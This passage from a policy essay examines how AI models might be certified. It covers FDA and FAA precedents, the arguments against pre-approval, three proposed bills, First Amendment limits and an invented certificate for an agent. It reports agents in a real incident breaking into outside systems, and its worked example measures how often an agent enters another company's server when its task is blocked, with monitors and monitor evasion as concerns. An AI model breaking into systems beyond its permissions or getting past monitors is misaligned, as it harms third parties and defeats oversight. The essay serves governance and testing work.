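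The harm can reach outsiders. Axios reports that in the July incident at OpenAI, the agents that broke into Hugging Face also entered a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account at another service. A certificate required only for public release would not have prevented this. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

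Just as the FDA controls human trials, an AI certifier could set conditions for training, testing and internal use as well as for release. OpenAI already imposes such conditions on itself for Astra, whose cyber capabilities require safeguards even inside the company. It encrypts saved copies of the model and monitors all work in which the model uses tools, with staff on call who can stop it. It also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, and access is then restricted for a period. An outside certifier could check that these controls exist and work.

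Finding developers who avoid the rules would be harder. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could detect large training runs through the computing power they need. This method would be less reliable if training became cheaper or developers moved abroad.

Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it in private. A tester should therefore assess such a model without its safeguards and after some deliberate attempts to make it more dangerous. The assessment has to come before publication, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

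A certificate for a public model could still help honest buyers. A hospital might choose a certified model over an uncertified one, much as private firms choose validated cryptography even when no law requires it. But the certificate would not stop a criminal from using an uncertified model they had already downloaded.

### The case against pre-approval

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering whether advanced models should be released only after they had been "proven safe", as drugs are. Neil Chilson replied in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* that the search for perfect safety has itself killed many people.

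Chilson's main example is propranolol, a beta blocker used for heart disease and high blood pressure. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Chilson cites expert estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. He also points to a 1988 protest at the FDA's headquarters, where more than 1,000 people demanded access to experimental AIDS treatments.

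According to Chilson, a lasting bias in how people judge officials makes an agency too cautious, even if its staff are honest and competent. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the public can see the victims and blame the agency. If it delays a good drug, the public doesn't see the people who die for lack of it (the "invisible graveyard"), and few officials lose their jobs.

The argument may be stronger for AI than for drugs, because delaying a general-purpose model could hold back medical diagnosis, drug discovery and network security, while delaying a drug affects patients with particular conditions. Large companies can pay for lawyers and survive the wait, but start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers often cannot. Chilson also thinks that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech looks like prior restraint (government censorship before publication), which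 the US Constitution almost always forbids.

The Cato Institute adds that any agency with this power is likely to be captured or politicised. The agency could order extra reviews to punish companies that the government dislikes, and it would be more tempted to do so with a product whose output can include opinions.

By the rule of three, no practical number of tests can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use, so an official who took "proven safe" literally could always ask for more tests. Approval would depend on when the official felt comfortable rather than on a standard the developer could meet.

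Chilson cites an estimate that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, and contrasts this with AI models that may last only 10 to 15 months. Most of those years are spent on research and trials rather than the FDA's review. The figure is still relevant, because Carpenter and Ezell consider the required experiments, not the agency's decision, to be the main burden of this kind of regulation.

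A delay also costs less when customers already have a good substitute. A patient with no treatment may die waiting for a drug, whereas most users of a delayed AI model can keep using the previous one. They lose only the improvement. In simple terms, a review is worthwhile if:

chance that it prevents a disaster × cost of the disaster > days of delay × benefit lost per day

Suppose a 30-day review costs users $50 million a day, or $1.5 billion in all, and the feared disaster would cost $500 billion. The review is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.3% chance of preventing that disaster. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. The AI Now Institute complains that evidence for the specific benefits of AI is also lacking. Better tests matter to both sides because the review's value depends on its chance of preventing the disaster. A review that usually misses the danger can cost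 more than it saves, even when the danger is real.

The objections are strongest against compulsory approval. Chilson himself supports voluntary testing, the development of standards and early access for people who defend computer networks. A voluntary certificate would not delay any release, and the objection about prior restraint would be much weaker. It could still favour large companies if customers began to insist on it, and officials could still refuse it for political reasons. Published reasons and a right of appeal would help guard against political refusals, and the Cato Institute lists both as advantages of a formal regime over the present one.

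### Aviation and medicine also began with poor tests

Comparing today's AI tests with modern drug trials makes AI look less suited to certification than it may be. Carpenter and Ezell recall that the 1906 drug law let the US government inspect medicines and remove them from sale but did not require approval beforehand, although a 1902 law had set up something like approval for vaccines. The government began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Regulators depended on advances in statistics, pharmacology and cancer research that were still being made. European regulators originally demanded less evidence than the FDA, but this did not weaken the American rules, and the Europeans later moved towards the FDA's standards.

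Aviation had misleading tests too. The British de Havilland Comet entered service in 1952 as the first jet airliner. Its maker had repeatedly pressurised a section of cabin to check for metal fatigue, and the section lasted far longer than an airliner was expected to fly. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after roughly 1,000 flights each. Investigators found that the company had earlier put the same section under much higher pressure to check its strength, which had made its metal more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft that carried passengers. Manufacturers now normally use separate airframes for strength and fatigue tests.

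An AI certifier could learn in the same way from models that pass its tests and then misbehave. But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and AI developers replace their models within months. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from, and that such risks may call for stricter rules from the start. A certifier could not wait for an accident to show that its tests for those risks were poor.

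## Drafting a public certificate for an AI model

A certificate for an AI model could be voluntary, required for federal purchase (like FIPS 140 validation), or required for release (like FDA approval). The text could be identical in all three cases, but a government needs much more authority to require a certificate for release.

### Choosing the legal force

A government needs little more than a budget and a competent agency to offer a voluntary certificate. Developers would apply if their customers or insurers asked for it. The risk is that officials attach a privilege to taking part, which puts developers who stay out at a disadvantage. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) sees this risk in Executive Order 14409. The order doesn't specify how long trusted partners may keep their early access to a model, so a model could remain limited to a favoured group indefinitely.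 Soon after the order came out, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to position themselves for selection. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model released. A voluntary certifier can avoid both problems by publishing its requirements and accepting applications from any developer.

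Requiring a certificate for government purchases would have more force and still not restrict private sales. A federal statute makes NIST's cryptography standards compulsory for agencies, and Congress could do the same for AI certificates. A president could do part of this alone under existing procurement powers, but those powers have limits. Courts in several parts of the country blocked a 2021 order that required federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A purchase condition also would not apply to developers that don't sell to the government, or to what a developer does with a model before selling it.

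Only a rule that requires a certificate before release can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it can also hold back a useful one. While tests of general-purpose models remain weak, it seems better to start by requiring certificates only for models the government buys. Agencies would gain experience with certificates, and a developer wrongly refused one would lose the government as a customer but could still sell to others.

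### The three bills of late 2026 as designs

The three major bills under discussion in Congress in December 2026 would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. They differ mainly in who tests a model and what must happen before its release.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
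|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Before release | The developer needs approval | No routine approval and no binding federal safety standards | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
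| Closest precedent | FDA approval, but with outside testers | A FIPS 140 laboratory whose report leads to no validation | FAA test pilots and factory inspectors |

Schiff announced the MONITOR bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and said he wanted a law to require them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Formal approval would be an improvement if the regulator had to publish its reasons and identify the exact version it had approved. Otherwise, the public would still learn only that officials had stopped objecting.

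The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its lead Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version. The revision keeps the independent verifiers. The original text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, details how they could work, though the revision may have changed some of the rules.

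Under the July text, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring were adequate. For each new model, the developer would publish a report on intended uses and the results of its own risk assessments. The public would therefore get an independent report on the developer and what ISO/IEC calls a supplier's declaration about the model, but no certificate for the model.

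The test for "adequate" is also loose. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods for judging this. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer, and the developer chooses which to hire. The bill does require verifiers to disclose their funding. The regulator must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The threat of losing the licence would matter a good deal, because the July text makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

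The SAFE draft comes closest to providing what a certificate needs, because the government would set the standards that a model must meet. Evaluators who do not depend on the developer for their pay would test models before internal use and before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a stated level of human oversight. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and describes the bill as a minimum that states can add to.

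The draft's greatest weakness is delay. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, OpenAI would release about seven more models if it kept up its pace from the second half of 2026. The July FRONTIER text was no faster. It gave the regulator 180 days to write licensing rules and developers up to a year after the first licence to hire a verifier, and the first report could take another six months. The total would be about two years, even if the regulator licensed a verifier on the day the rules were due.

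Supporters of these approaches disagree about who should write the requirements. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers because detailed technical standards written into law would not adapt as models and best practices change. His objection is a good reason not to put a test score in a statute, but it applies less to a certifier that can revise its published requirements, as the FAA does when it writes special conditions for an unusual aircraft.

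Every design also depends on having enough staff to finish reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations in which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI were short of staff, developers could release models before their evaluations were complete. Making certification a condition of purchase handles this problem better, because a model stays uncertified until its review is finished.

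### Statutes and free speech

Executive Order 14409 cites no law that would let the government require licences, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly have blocked a licensing requirement without such a law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) likewise concludes that approval before release needs a new statute, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorisation from Congress before letting an agency decide a matter of great economic and political importance. The paper considers slow administrative procedure a bigger obstacle to approval rules than the Constitution.

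The main constitutional objection to an approval rule is that it could be a prior restraint on speech protected by the First Amendment. The nearest precedent comes from cryptography. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court held in 1996 that its source code, which people can read, was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again.

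Mark and Scher read the case as distinguishing code that communicates ideas to people from code that merely instructs a machine. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with the model, but probably not its weights. No Supreme Court decision settles these questions. A developer that wants to publish its weights for researchers would have a better First Amendment argument than one that sells access to a model running on its own servers.

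Even if a court treated a model's release as speech, Mark and Scher expect it to accept an approval scheme with enough procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to prove its case, any ban before a court ruling had to be brief, and the court had to decide promptly. The emergency orders in the July FRONTIER bill broadly follow this pattern. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic's customers never learned those conditions during the Fable shutdown.

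Rules that classify AI research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher think the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

A voluntary certificate largely avoids these problems, and a purchase condition is also fairly safe if it concerns the product. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government could not use its funding to make organisations adopt its views outside the programme it was paying for. Whatever the certificate's legal force, its requirements should therefore cover what a model does, such as breaking into a network, and not the opinions it expresses.

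### An invented certificate

Suppose Corvane AI wants to sell federal agencies Heron 3.1, an agent that does office and software work on a customer's computers. Agencies may buy it only if it has an active certificate. The certificate covers only the danger that the agent will break into another system when something blocks its task. The company, model, certifier, laboratory, standard and all the figures are invented.

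| Field | Entry (invented example) | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Number and status | AI-0017, active | FIPS 140: certificate number and public entry |
| Holder | Corvane AI | FAA: data sheet |
| Model identity | Heron 3.1; weights hash 7f3a…c91e; manifest hash 02bd…6e48 | FIPS 140: exact version |
| Configuration | System prompt 12; Watchgate 2.4 monitor; web browser, command line and email; at most two hours of computing per task | FAA: operating limitations |
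| Intended use | Office and software tasks on the customer's own systems | FDA: intended use |
| Requirement | Standard A-4, January 2027: unauthorised entry in fewer than 0.5% of blocked tasks, with 95% confidence | FAA: certification basis |
| Claim | In 1,200 blocked tasks, Heron 3.1 entered one system without permission. For tasks like these, the failure rate is below 0.4%, with 95% confidence | FDA: agreed labelling |
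| Tests | 1,200 separately written tasks, one attempt at each, under a plan registered on 11 January 2027. Heron mentioned being tested in 31. The certifier repeated 120 at random and saw no failures | FDA: trial registration; FAA: the certifier's own tests |
| Access given | Weights, monitor, complete logs and the model's written reasoning, but no training data | FAA: access to the product and records |
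| Tester and funding | Aldgate Laboratory, accredited and assigned by the certifier; fixed fee of $900,000 from a fund that all applicants pay into | FIPS 140: named laboratory; FDA: disclosure of financial interests |
| Exclusions | Malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails; users who request a break-in; biological and chemical misuse; fine-tuned or compressed copies | FIPS 140: caveats; FDA: limits on use |
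| Expiry | 15 September 2027, six months after issue | FIPS 140: sunset date |
| Events that void it | New weights, a new tool, more computing per task, or a monitor that is weakened or switched off | FAA: rules on changes |
| Confidential annex | 640 pages, hash c5e9…13fa, with a public list of what it contains and why | FDA: protection of trade secrets |
| Signature | Federal AI Certification Office, using ML-DSA | FIPS 140: approved algorithms |

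Some events should suspend the certificate until the certifier has investigated, such as a confirmed break-in by Heron at a customer's site or a newly published way to get past the monitor. The July FRONTIER text gives verifiers seven days to report that an earlier finding no longer holds, and Aldgate could have the same duty. Corvane could strengthen the monitor without a new review if the certifier had approved a change control plan.

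### Identifying the model

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. Aldgate calculates the hash from the copy it tests, so Corvane cannot quietly submit one model and sell another under the same hash.

The weights alone don't determine how an agent behaves, so Corvane also writes a manifest that lists the hashes of the weights, system prompt, monitor and tool software, along with settings such as the computing limit. The hash of the manifest identifies the whole configuration. If the system prompt is short, an outsider could guess its wording and confirm the guess by calculating the hash. Corvane can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it and giving that number only to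 the tester and certifier.

Customers who download a model can check the hash of its weights, but Heron runs on Corvane's servers, so its customers have to rely on a signed statement from Corvane that it is serving the certified configuration. Unless the certifier checks that statement, the hash on a hosted model's certificate identifies what Aldgate tested but not what the customer is using. The certifier could inspect the servers without warning, or require hardware that signs a record of the software it has loaded.

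Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. The compressed file has a different hash and needs its own tests, even if the two versions seem to behave alike.

### Setting the number of trials

Each of the 1,200 tasks gives Heron an ordinary job and then blocks the permitted way to finish it. In one, a password has expired, and a copy of the file Heron needs is on another company's poorly protected server. Heron fails if it gets into that server before the monitor stops it.

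The rule of three applies only to a record without failures, and Heron failed once. The same 5% calculation must therefore cover two results, no failures or one. If λ is the expected number of failures in 1,200 tasks, the chance of none is about e^(−λ) and the chance of exactly one is about λe^(−λ). Adding them gives:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05

This holds when λ is about 4.74, so the upper limit on the failure rate is:

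4.74 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 0.4%

With two failures, λ would be about 6.3 and the limit about 0.52%. Heron would then have missed the 0.5% requirement.

A smaller test of 600 tasks would have been cheaper, but a model could meet the requirement only by passing every task. The table compares the two plans for a model exactly at the 0.5% limit and one that fails a tenth as often.

| Test plan | Chance that the model at the limit passes | Chance that the better model passes |
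|---|---|---|
| 600 tasks, no failures allowed | 5% | 74% |
| 1,200 tasks, one failure allowed | 1.7% | 88% |

The larger test is better for both the public and a careful developer, but Corvane must choose the number of tasks in advance. If it could keep adding tasks after a failure until the result looked good enough, a poor model would have much more than a 5% chance of passing. Readers can use the registered plan to check that Corvane did not do this.

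### Wording the claim

| Badly worded claim | Supportable claim |
|---|---|
| "Heron 3.1 is safe." | "With the listed monitor and tools, Heron 3.1 entered one system without permission in 1,200 blocked tasks. For tasks like these, the failure rate is below 0.4%, with 95% confidence." |

The claim on the left is too broad to test, while the one on the right specifies an action, the conditions and a rate, so another laboratory could repeat the test and find the claim wrong.

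A claim can be unsupportable even if its number is accurate. Corvane's marketing staff might prefer to call Heron "99.9% secure" because it passed 1,199 of the 1,200 tasks, but readers would assume that the figure covered attacks by hackers, which the certificate excludes. The certifier should therefore approve specific wording and make Corvane use it in full wherever the company mentions the certificate.

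Buyers can also use the supportable claim to estimate their own risk. Suppose a veterans' hospital gives Heron 10,000 tasks a month and something blocks one in 100 of them, or 100 a month. At the observed rate of one failure in 1,200, the hospital could expect about one break-in a year. At the upper limit of 0.4%, it could expect one every two and a half months. The hospital may reasonably decide that this is too many and keep Heron away from the pharmacy's network, even though the certificate is accurate and Heron met the standard.

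### What goes in the confidential annex

The annex contains the test tasks, the full logs, the text of the system prompt, the design of the monitor and a detailed account of how Heron got into the server. The public certificate should include the number of tasks, the failure, the requirement and the decision.

Corvane and the certifier's reviewers may read the whole annex. Aldgate's testers may read everything connected with their work, and the body that accredits Aldgate may inspect its methods. Government security specialists with the necessary clearance may read the account of the break-in. A court can examine the annex in private if Corvane appeals or a victim sues, and the congressional committees that oversee the certifier can ask for it. Rival developers and ordinary buyers are not allowed to see the annex. An agency that wants to connect Heron to a sensitive network could receive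 a summary of the failure under a confidentiality agreement.

The July FRONTIER text has useful rules for limiting the size of such an annex. The public version of a report may omit only what is reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and it must describe and justify each omission. The federal and state attorneys general can ask the regulator to review an omission that seems too broad, and the regulator has 30 days to decide. But the text exempts reports held by the regulator from the Freedom of Information Act and leaves the developer to publish the public version on its own website. For a certificate, the certifier should publish the public version itself, so that the developer cannot delay it or take it down.

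The public certificate gives the annex's hash, so if a dispute reaches court years later, the judge can confirm that nobody has replaced the annex since the certificate was issued.

### Checking the signature and the status list

The certifier signs the certificate with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the certifier issued this text and that nobody has altered it. ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, suits a certificate that courts may need to rely on many years later.

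A certificate's signature stays valid after the certificate is revoked, so buyers also need the public status list. It should show whether each certificate is active, suspended, expired or revoked, with dates and reasons, in a format software can read. Corvane's customers could then set Heron to stop automatically when its status changed. The list should also include refusals, just as the FDA now publishes its rejection letters.

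### A checklist for judging a certificate

| Question | How a fault would show |
|---|---|
| Does it identify the model you are using? | It gives only a marketing name, or the developer will not sign a statement that it is serving the certified configuration |
| Could a test prove the claim wrong? | The claim uses words such as "safe" or "secure" without an action, conditions and a rate |
| Did the requirement and test plan come first? | The pass mark is missing, or the plan's registration date is later than the first test |
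| Were the trials independent? | A large number of trials comes from a small number of basic scenarios |
| Did the tester see enough? | The access field is blank or vague, or the tester saw only what an ordinary customer sees |
| Who chose and paid the tester? | The developer did both, or the certificate does not say |
| Does it cover your main concern? | Your use is outside the intended use, or the danger you fear is among the exclusions |
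| Are the secrets justified? | The public version omits results or leaves large gaps without reasons |
| Is it still valid? | The signature fails, the expiry date has passed, or the status list shows a suspension |
| Does the certifier ever say no? | After many applications, the public list still shows no refusals, suspensions or revocations |
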